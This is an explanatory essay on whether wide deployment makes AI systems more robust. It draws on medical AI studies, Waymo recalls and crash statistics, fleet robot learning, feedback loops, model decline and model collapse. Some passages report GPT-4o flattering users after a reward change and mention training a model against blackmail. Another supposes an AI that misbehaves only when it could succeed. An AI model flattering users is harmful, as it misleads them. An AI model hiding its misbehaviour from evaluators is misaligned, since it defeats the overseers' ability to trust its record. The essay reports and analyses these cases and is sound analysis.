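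Training a model on data from many sites doesn't guarantee good results, even at those sites. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition for models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. The organisers sent 41 models to 32 institutions on six continents, so that hospitals could test them without releasing patient data. Some of the institutions had also supplied training scans, from different patients than those in the test scans.

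The score was the Dice coefficient, which compares a model's outline $A$ with an expert's outline $B$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The overlap score is 1 when the outlines match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. The winning model's median score was above 0.9 at most institutions, while two experts outlining the same tumour typically reach about 0.83. But the model did noticeably worse at some institutions and failed badly on individual patients at others. These failures occurred both at institutions that had supplied training scans and at new ones.

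Scores differed much more between institutions than between the top models at the same institution, so a hospital where the winner did badly would have gained little from choosing another leading model. Some failures came more from unusual patients than from unusual hospitals. For example, the winning model mistook signs of another disease for swelling around the tumour, and it missed small growths separate from the main one. Such failures can happen even at a hospital whose data was used in training, because its next patient may not resemble any in the training set.

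Some apparent failures may also have been errors in the experts' outlines. One of the organisers inspected 1,201 test cases and found major errors in 125, such as empty outlines or duplicate scans. Zenk and colleagues removed these cases from the final analysis, and the results didn't change significantly. They conclude that current models may need adapting to each institution before widespread use.

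### Detecting harmful shift

A hospital that adapts a model also needs to know when to do it again. Checking its predictions against outcomes is the most direct way, but the outcomes may arrive too late. Subasri and colleagues therefore built a detector that needs only the model's predictions. It works in four steps:

1. Run the mortality model on a reference group of past patients and record the predicted risks.
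2. Run the same model on patients from the most recent 14 days.
3. Use a statistical test to check whether the two sets of predictions could plausibly come from the same distribution.
4. If they probably don't, raise an alarm and train the model further on recent patients whose outcomes are known.

The model uses 91 measurements per patient, and almost any two groups of patients will differ in some of them. Comparing the model's predictions instead of these measurements filters out differences that don't affect the model. For example, when two hospitals replaced their test for heart damage with a more sensitive one, the detector found no shift. It did find a shift at another hospital, where doctors changed how often they ordered blood tests for heart failure and blood clots. The shifts it detected also harmed performance, with AUROC for patients with respiratory disease falling by 0.12.

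The detector found no shift when the researchers compared the whole COVID-19 period with earlier years, but with a 14-day window, it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

The detector doesn't use data on outcomes, so it can't detect concept shift, in which the same measurements come to predict different outcomes. Suppose a new treatment halves the death rate of patients whose measurements look the same as before. The model's predictions won't change, so the detector won't raise an alert, even though the model now overstates everyone's risk.

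In a simulation on records from March 2019 to August 2020, updating the model after an alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals or leaving it locked. The best version used data from the previous 60 days. Training for too long on recent data made the model lose what it had learned earlier. The published AUROC gain of 0.44 over the locked model is hard to believe, though the direction of the result is more credible. Even if the locked model had dropped to chance (0.5), the updated one would have had to reach 0.94, while the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the groups of diseases for which the paper gives figures.

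### Eye screening in India and Thailand

Some medical models do well in new places. Bertram, Ophey and colleagues (2026), in *ActiTect*, trained a model on wrist-sensor recordings from 78 people in Germany to detect a sleep disorder that often precedes Parkinson's disease. Its AUROC was 0.95 in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training group for testing. On new people at the same site it was 0.86, and in groups from Oxford and Denmark it was 0.84 and 0.94. Most of the loss appeared at the original site, and moving to another country added little. However, all the recordings came from the same type of sensor with the same settings, which removed a common reason models do worse at new sites.

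The strongest success in routine use comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Aravind Eye Hospital in southern India has screened more than 600,000 patients with a Google system that detects the disease in photographs of the eye. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Arthur Brant and colleagues compared the system's grades with those of US ophthalmologists who graded the same photographs. They used a random sample of about 1% of the patients, drawn from 45 sites between 2019 and 2023.

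The system caught 97.0% of patients with severe disease and correctly ruled it out in 96.4% of the others. It rated the remaining severe cases as moderate, which was still enough to refer them to a specialist. About half of the patients it classed as severe did not have severe disease, because only 3.7% of those screened did. That rate of false positives is usually acceptable in screening when the system catches nearly everyone with the disease.

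This is unusually good evidence because it covers four and a half years of ordinary use at many sites, but it is weaker evidence that the system can handle unfamiliar places. When Google's researchers first described the algorithm in 2016, its training photographs came from the United States and three Indian eye hospitals, including Aravind. The deployment therefore involved new patients and mostly new screening sites, but a population already represented in the training data. The accuracy figures also exclude photographs that the ophthalmologists could not grade, about 13% of the sample.

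Google's system faced harder conditions in Thailand. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), by Emma Beede and colleagues, describes its introduction in 11 clinics there. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly. The system didn't grade photographs below a certain quality, and in the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 (21%), including some that a person could have read. Patients whose photographs it rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Slow internet connections also delayed the screening.

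The difficulties in the first clinics came mainly from lighting, connections and travel, rather than the system's medical judgement. In a later study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, published in 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found that the system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for specialists reading the same photographs. More varied training photographs might have helped the system grade dim images, but they wouldn't have reduced the distance patients had to travel to see a specialist.

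### When the public asks the questions

A medical model's environment can also change within the same hospital, if different people start using it. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in Britain, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Participants read descriptions of a patient's situation, such as a sudden severe headache, and had to decide what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. Some consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

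| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People who used a language model did no better than the control group on either measure, so the conversations largely failed to pass on the models' medical knowledge.

The transcripts suggest that information was lost in both directions. Participants often left out symptoms that the model needed, whereas the models working alone had received the whole description at once. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but usually alongside wrong ones, and participants often failed to pick out the right one. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding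 around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Ordinary testing would not have predicted this. The models' scores on medical exam questions were much higher than the scores of the people using them. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by another language model. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results poorly predicted where real people would struggle. A developer could therefore test a model on thousands of varied simulated patients and still not learn how it performs with the public.

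The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone who is really ill may describe the symptoms more fully or be too distressed to do so. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones are more capable. Their questions to users may be better, but the older models could already identify the right condition about 95% of the time, so greater medical knowledge alone could not close much of the gap.

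Trained users can benefit more from the same technology. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. A tool built on GPT-4o read clinicians' notes during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The clinicians already knew which symptoms to record and could judge the tool's advice, and Penda had coached them in using the tool.

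## Does running a system in many places make it more robust?

A finished system doesn't change with use, but running it in more places can give the developer examples of failures nobody foresaw, data for retraining, and evidence of how often the system fails. The examples and the data can make a later version more robust, if the developer uses them well. The evidence of how often the system fails helps people decide how far to trust it, but doesn't by itself make the system more robust.

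### From a failure to a fix

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo looked into similar situations and recalled about 3,800 cars, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026). The recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the fault: on faster roads, a car might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. All the affected cars received an interim remedy, so an incident in Texas changed how cars drove in other states.

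Getting from a failure to a fix takes six steps, and the process can break at any of them.

1. Someone notices the failure. A crash is hard to miss, but a car that doesn't recognise a closed lane drives on as normal, and its software has nothing to report.
2. The system records what happened. Records can have gaps where they matter. In the robot experiment described below, when a robot's control program crashed, the attempt it was making vanished from the data.
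3. Engineers diagnose the cause. Several causes may fit the same recording.
4. They make a fix, by retraining the model, adding a rule or keeping the system out of the situation. Keeping it out protects people, but the model is as weak there as before.
5. They test the fix. Replaying the recorded failures isn't enough, because a fix may work on those and fail elsewhere, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's training against blackmail did.
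6. They send out the update. Waymo owns its cars and can update them all within weeks. Hospitals can be much slower, as they were in replacing the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

Deploying more widely mostly speeds up the first two steps. The other four depend on engineers, who may get more failures than they can work through.

A log of failures also gives a rough idea of how many kinds are still undiscovered. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published an estimate that he credited to Alan Turing. If the log holds $n$ failures, and $f_1$ kinds of failure appear in it exactly once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about

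$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If a log contains 200 failures and 30 kinds of failure have occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 30/200, or 15%. The estimate assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same, so it doesn't apply to a city where the system has never run.

### Ninety-six robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an experiment in which up to 96 robots learned from their own work. The robots, all the same model, did five tabletop jobs, including folding a T-shirt, putting screws into a stool, and packing a phone and its accessories into a box. The policy for each job had already been trained on human demonstrations and corrections. After that, people only marked each attempt as a success or a failure, reset the table, and watched for safety problems.

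The method uses failures to choose what to train on. For each failed attempt, the software took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end and searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained the shared policy more often on what the successful robots had done at those moments, and sent the new version back to the fleet. A robot that fumbled a charger could therefore learn from one that had handled it successfully.

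With 96 robots, success at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3% in 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. Average success across the five jobs, using the largest fleet tried for each, rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. The 96 robots completed 9,834 attempts in one day's run.

The improvement depended on choosing the right experience to train on. With 16 robots, the phone-packing policy reached 86.7%. When the researchers trained it on the successful attempts without using the failures to choose among them, it reached only 64.2%, lower than before the robots started practising.

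Larger fleets generally did better, but the experiment doesn't show that variety was the reason. Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so 96 robots supplied roughly six times as much data as 16. A fairer test of variety would compare 96 robots working for one day with 16 working for six. The jobs also stayed the same throughout, and the two test robots were the same model as the others, differing only in the ways that units of one model do, such as calibration. The result is good evidence that a fleet can get better at a job by doing it, but little evidence of how it would do in new homes or at new jobs.

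There is one hint that narrow experience can hurt. In the earlier stage, when people corrected a single robot, the corrections could leave the policy for the harder jobs worse than before. The researchers suggest that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. But a single robot also supplied the least data, so a lack of data could also explain the decline.

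### Releasing in stages

If use reveals failures that testing misses, a developer can release a system to a few people first, fix what goes wrong, and then release it to more. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that it couldn't predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology, and that "learning from real-world use is a critical component" of making systems safer over time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He also argued that gradual release gives people and institutions time to adapt, a benefit that doesn't depend on the model improving.

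A release small enough to limit harm can reveal common faults, but it is too small to reveal rare ones. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations a day with a new chatbot. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will appear about once a day, and the developer can fix it before many people encounter it. If the chatbot had launched to 100 million users, the same fault would have occurred 100,000 times on the first day. But a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would take the small group nearly three years to find, while 100 million users would encounter it 100 times a day.

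The main objection is that some failures are too severe to learn from. Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that it is unworkable to "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience" with a disaster that would end or permanently cripple humanity. The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever a developer can't undo a release. A company that has published a model's parameters can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so if it finds a fault, it may have no way to fix those copies.

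Altman partly accepts the objection in his essay, where he says that the risks of deployment could come to outweigh the benefits and that OpenAI would then change its plans significantly. The disagreement is largely about whether milder failures give warning of serious ones. If they usually do, a careful developer can learn from them. For example, a robotaxi that enters an empty closed lane shows developers that it might also enter a lane with workers in it. But an AI system that misbehaves only when it has a real chance of succeeding might give no such warning, and a long record of good behaviour in minor tasks would then be poor evidence of how it would behave in major ones.

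### Waymo's crash record

Waymo is the most useful case among road vehicles because it runs a large fleet, changes its software often and must report faults to regulators. It offered driverless rides in five cities around the end of 2025, according to CBS News. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that it operated in 15 cities by November 2026, although *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) counts 13 operating areas. Before opening in a new city, the company tests its cars on closed courses and then in phases on public roads.

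Waymo also believes that experience has taught its engineers things that testing could not. The first lesson in its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is that cars need other kinds of sensors besides cameras. Such a lesson can benefit every later version of the system, wherever it drives.

Waymo compares its crashes through June 2026 with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Over 271 million driverless miles in five areas, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death (55 fewer) and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off (357 fewer). These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's cars had so few serious crashes that, allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The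 airbag figure is more certain because it is based on more crashes, about 78 where human drivers would have had about 435.

An independent study also found that Waymo's vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The advantage varied by location, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

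Waymo's advantage has held steady as the service has grown. The reduction in crashes with any injury was 82% in Waymo's analysis of 170 million miles and still 82% at 220 million, when Waymo (2026) first included Atlanta. Potter gives the same figure for November in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. This is some evidence that the system is robust, but it doesn't show that driving in more cities made the cars safer, because the figure for injury crashes didn't improve.

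The average also wouldn't clearly show trouble in a new city. Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles account for 89% of the miles, and Atlanta for only 3%. If Waymo's cars had crashed as often as human drivers in Atlanta and 82% less often elsewhere, the overall reduction would have been about 79%. The comparison doesn't include the cities Waymo has added since then.

The comparison provides even less evidence about unusual roads. According to an earlier version of Waymo's page, the human benchmarks cover surface streets but not freeways. Quartz (2026) reports a related criticism from analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

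### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to selected members of the public in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025). It already operated in these cities but had not offered the public driverless freeway trips before. Within six months the cars had repeatedly driven into lanes closed for construction. The dates below, up to June, come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA.

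| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area by driving between cones. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| 16 to 29 June | The cars receive new software. Freeway rides start again on 25 June |
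| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, report the autumn incidents from the later recall documents. Potter dates an incident with three cars near Burlingame to 5 November, so it isn't clear whether the documents describe the same one. If they do, and Potter's date is right, the incident happened before the update and can't show whether the update worked.

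The June repair made the software better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight against other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. Still, the cause remained somewhat uncertain, because Waymo attributed the failures to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. A car that detects the cones but misjudges their importance needs a different fix from one that doesn't detect them.

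California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues Waymo's permit there, concluded that earlier corrections hadn't stopped the incursions. It also cited a car that tried to pass police running a traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, points out that traffic breaks can also confuse people who have never seen one, but that these people slow down and stay behind the police. He expects Waymo to meet and solve such situations "recall by recall".

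One of the November recalls covers closed freeway lanes, and the other covers junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo finished the hand-signal update on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It still had no final remedy for closed lanes as of 30 November, when Rivers reported that the recalls appeared to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo had stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide but was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. California wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban, and has set no date.

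Like the closed-lane fault, a fault involving school buses came back. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo's December 2025 recall of its software, which could let cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

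These cases show that a company can notice a failure, diagnose it, update every car and still see the same kind of failure again, but they don't show why. The June fix may have worked only for the closures Waymo had recorded, a later software change may have weakened it, or the cars may have passed more closures in the autumn. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how many closures the cars met before and after the fix, and how many they handled correctly. We would need the same counts for school buses, because a growing fleet meets more of them, and total violations could rise even if each car had become less likely to commit one.

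The cases also don't show that wide deployment made Waymo's cars worse. The company might never have found these faults with a smaller fleet, and it reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents in closed lanes. Those incidents therefore don't affect the crash comparison, which leaves out driving through a construction zone unless it causes a crash.

### How much can a clean record prove?

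The calculation used earlier for a model that never resorts to blackmail works for miles too. If a system fails at a rate of $p$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a failure is about $e^{-pn}$. This falls to 5% when $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so after $n$ miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car has a lower rate, it would have to drive

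$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need twelve and a half years. Waymo was already driving more than 4 million miles a week when it published its analysis of 170 million miles, and at that pace 275 million takes about 16 months. This is something only wide deployment can provide. But a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the upper bound after one failure is about $4.7/n$.

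Tests before deployment cover far fewer miles. California requires 50,000 miles at each phase of testing for ordinary-sized vehicles, first with a safety driver and then without (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Completing 50,000 miles without a failure rules out only failure rates above about one per 17,000 miles. At the human rate in the independent study, 4.06 crashes per million miles, an average driver would have about an 82% chance of driving that far without a crash. Such a test can catch a bad system, but passing it doesn't show that a system is safer than a human driver.

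Even Waymo's total provides much less evidence about rare conditions. If heavy rain made up 1% of its 270 million miles, Waymo would have driven only 2.7 million miles in heavy rain. With no failures in those miles, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one every 900,000 miles, which is 100 times weaker than the bound for all driving. A condition that made up 0.01% of the total would account for 27,000 miles and, again with no failures, the bound would be about one failure every 9,000 miles.

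This matters most when a company expands. Suppose its cars fail once every 900,000 miles in heavy rain and never in other conditions. If 1% of their miles are in heavy rain, they fail once every 90 million miles overall. In a new city where 10% of the miles are in heavy rain, the same cars would fail once every 9 million miles.

The bound also assumes that failures are independent, but cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. In spring, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes at least 13 times over 38 days, but on only three dates. If we count 13 separate failures, nine days without an incident after a fix would be enough to rule out the old rate with 95% confidence. If we count three, we would need 38 days. Waymo's cars returned to the freeways on 25 June and the autumn incidents began in October, so a summer without incidents could have passed either test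 and still been misleading.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the system stays the same for all $n$ miles. Waymo's doesn't, because the company keeps changing the software to fix the problems it finds. Strictly, each update restarts the count, since slightly different software drove the older miles. But most updates leave most behaviour unchanged, so the older miles still provide some evidence, though least about the situations the update was meant to change. A developer who wants to know whether a fix for closed lanes works can't use 270 million miles driven before it, and has to test the new version on many closed lanes.

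## Can deployment make a system less robust?

Wide use can also make a system less robust. Users may reward the wrong behaviour, and a system that influences people changes the data its successors are trained on. Retraining on recent data can erase older skills. When many people rely on the same system, one fault can affect all of them at once.

### Flattery in ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

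OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

For example, suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while 60% of users would approve of the frank answer and 90% of the flattering one. The main signal alone favours the frank answer, but if training adds the approval rate to that score, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.4. Ratings from ten times as many users would measure the preference for flattery more precisely, but the flattering answer would still win.

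OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but this trial relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, so it shared a weakness with the training. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive trial. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it had changed the model's standing instructions in response to what it saw. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

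Real use revealed the problem within days after tests had missed it, but feedback from real use had probably helped cause it. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help if people come to regret being flattered, but some may stay satisfied for months with a model that agrees with them.

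### When a warning prevents the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A hospital warning can instead make the predicted outcome less likely.

Suppose 40% of patients with a certain warning sign would die without extra treatment, compared with 10% of other patients. A model learns this from old records and warns doctors, whose treatment cuts the death rate among patients with the sign to 10%. In the new records, patients with and without the sign die equally often. A model retrained on those records would learn that the sign is harmless and stop giving the warning, and the death rate among patients with the sign would return to 40%.

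What happens over many rounds depends on how strongly the predictions affect the outcomes. Suppose doctors treat patients in proportion to their predicted risk, so each percentage point of predicted risk prevents 0.75 points of actual risk. If version $t$ predicts a risk of $f_t$ per cent for patients with the sign, the next version learns

$$f_{t+1} = 40 - 0.75 f_t.$$

The predictions go from 40% to 10%, then 32.5%, then 15.6%, and eventually settle at about 22.9%. If each percentage point of predicted risk prevented a full point of actual risk, the predictions would swing between 40% and 0% forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain conditions on the training objective, retraining converges if the model's influence on the data is small enough. Without those conditions, retraining may never converge.

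Once its predictions settle, the model accurately predicts that 22.9% of these patients will die. The first model predicted that 40% would die when only 10% did, but it saved more lives. A hospital that chose between them by comparing predictions with outcomes would choose the worse one. Perdomo and colleagues also show that a model can stay the same when retrained without being the most accurate one available.

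Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about systems that strongly influence their own data. If clicks on a website depend 90% on how prominently it displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, a system that is repeatedly retrained can still learn to rank items by quality. For this to work, the developer has to penalise large predictions or rescale them after each round, and the sizes of the predictions may be wrong even when the ranking is right.

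That result is less reassuring for hospitals, because warnings help some patients more than others. In Hardt's formula for this case, without a penalty, the prediction for each patient settles at

$$\frac{s}{1 - \beta},$$

where $s$ is the patient's risk without the model and $\beta$ is the effect of each point of predicted risk. For the treatable patients above, $s$ is 40% and $\beta$ is −0.75, which gives 22.9%. A patient with a 30% risk that no treatment can reduce has a $\beta$ of zero and keeps a prediction of 30%. The retrained model therefore ranks the patient nobody can help above the one whom a warning could save. A strong enough penalty would restore the right order in this example, but the model would then greatly understate both patients' risk.

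*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) simulated these effects using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The simulations varied how often doctors followed the models and how well the treatments worked, with each model set to catch 90% of cases. After a single retraining, the specificity of a model for predicting death fell by between 9% and 39%, which means more false alarms. Models also interfered with each other. The death model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower when it was built after a model for kidney injury was already in use.

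These are simulations, and hospitals rarely know in advance how closely doctors will follow a model. But studies that find retraining helpful often leave out the feedback. For example, the Toronto simulation in which retraining worked well replayed past records, so the retrained model's warnings couldn't affect what happened to the patients.

Vaid and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have to record when they use a model, so that developers can account for its influence. Even that may not be enough if doctors act on every warning, because they would leave no patients with the same signs untreated for comparison. Similar hospitals that haven't yet adopted the model could provide those patients, which is a reason to introduce it at different times in different places.

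### Decline over time

A system can also get worse because the world changes, even if its parameters don't. For example, a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches did well in 2008, but by 2013 it was predicting twice the true number. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and measures the same kind of decline in six tasks by training models on earlier years and testing them on later ones. The table compares pooled training on all the earlier data with incremental training, which updates the model one period at a time.

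| Task | Pooled training, earlier period | Pooled training, later period | Incremental training, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying yearbook photographs by gender | 98.0 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
| Identifying land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 44.3 |
| Predicting readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 62.2 |
| Predicting death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 63.4 |
| Sorting news headlines by topic | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.6 |
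| Sorting scientific papers by field | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.3 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except those for deaths in hospital, which are AUROC times 100. Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, although the pooled-training scores in the table fell by about 15% on average. They included only datasets where performance dropped substantially, so a typical system may decline less.

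*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) found that models' performance declined even when the data had no abrupt changes. The researchers tested four types of model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments, training a model on one year of data and testing it some time later. Performance got worse with age in 91% of the combinations. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a year and then failed suddenly, so good performance in the first year is weak evidence about performance in the second. On one dataset, a neural network deteriorated sharply after about a year, while a simple linear model stayed accurate.

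More recent hospital studies suggest that regular retraining can prevent much of the decline. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated the use of a model that predicts which children a hospital will admit. Without retraining, its AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. With weekly retraining, it was 0.838 in 2024. Monthly retraining worked about as well overall.

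The decline can also happen without a drop in AUROC, the usual measure. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a similar model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 had an AUROC of 0.860 in training and 0.875 over the next six years. But its average error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The model still ranked patients well, but it was wrong about how many the hospital would admit.

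### Updates that erase old skills

Retraining can also make a model lose existing skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on new data changes the parameters that store old skills, and if the new data contain no examples of an old task, training doesn't penalise the model for getting worse at it. A driving model retrained only on summer recordings could get worse at driving in snow without any increase in its errors on the training data.

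Yao and colleagues tested incremental training, which pulls a model towards the most recent periods. This helped with scientific papers, where the later papers probably resembled the most recent ones in the training data. But on satellite images, the incrementally trained model scored almost 10 points lower than one trained on pooled data. This is only indirect evidence of forgetting, because they tested both models on later data instead of the old tasks. The forgetting in the Toronto hospital model is more direct evidence.

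Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old data into each update and testing the new version on old environments as well as new ones. But Vela and colleagues point out that old data may be out of date, while data from a short recent period may leave out something important. When they trained a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, its errors varied more with the seasons and peaked higher.

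Medicine still has little systematic guidance on how to manage this. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic researchers concentrate on building new models and should also study retraining.

### Training on model output

When people publish text written by a chatbot, it can end up in the training data for later models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes how models can deteriorate when each generation trains on the output of the one before, a process called model collapse. After nine generations, one model responded to a passage about church towers with a list of differently coloured jackrabbits.

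When models train on the output of earlier models, rare content tends to disappear first. Suppose a phrase makes up 1% of what a model writes, and its successor trains on a random sample of 100 phrases from that output. There is a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) that the sample won't contain the phrase. The successor may then never produce it, and no later generation can recover it from model output alone. This matters for robustness because unusual situations often appear rarely in the training data.

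Fresh human data can bring the phrase back. Hardt analyses an idealised case in which each new model trains on a mixture of human text and the previous model's output. If a share $\lambda$ of the mixture comes from the model, the difference between the model and human text after $t$ rounds is

$$\lambda^{t} \times \text{the original difference}.$$

With 90% model output, about a third of the original difference remains after ten rounds. With 100%, the difference stays the same. The calculation assumes unlimited data and perfect training, but real models train on limited samples and make errors, so without human data they can keep drifting.

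Developers may also keep all their old data and add to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when model output accumulated alongside the original human data instead of replacing it. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites later work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, and another study that found collapse even with mixed data. In Hardt's idealised case, accumulation still works, though much more slowly, if fresh human text keeps arriving. If human text makes up 10% of each addition, halving the remaining difference eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed.

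The researchers disagree partly because they study different mixtures and measure failure differently. They agree much more about the extreme case, in which models train only on model output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable in that case, and that it typically appears within a few generations when there is too little fresh real data. A developer whose product is widely used therefore has a reason to keep a supply of human data that its own models haven't influenced.

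### One fault in every copy

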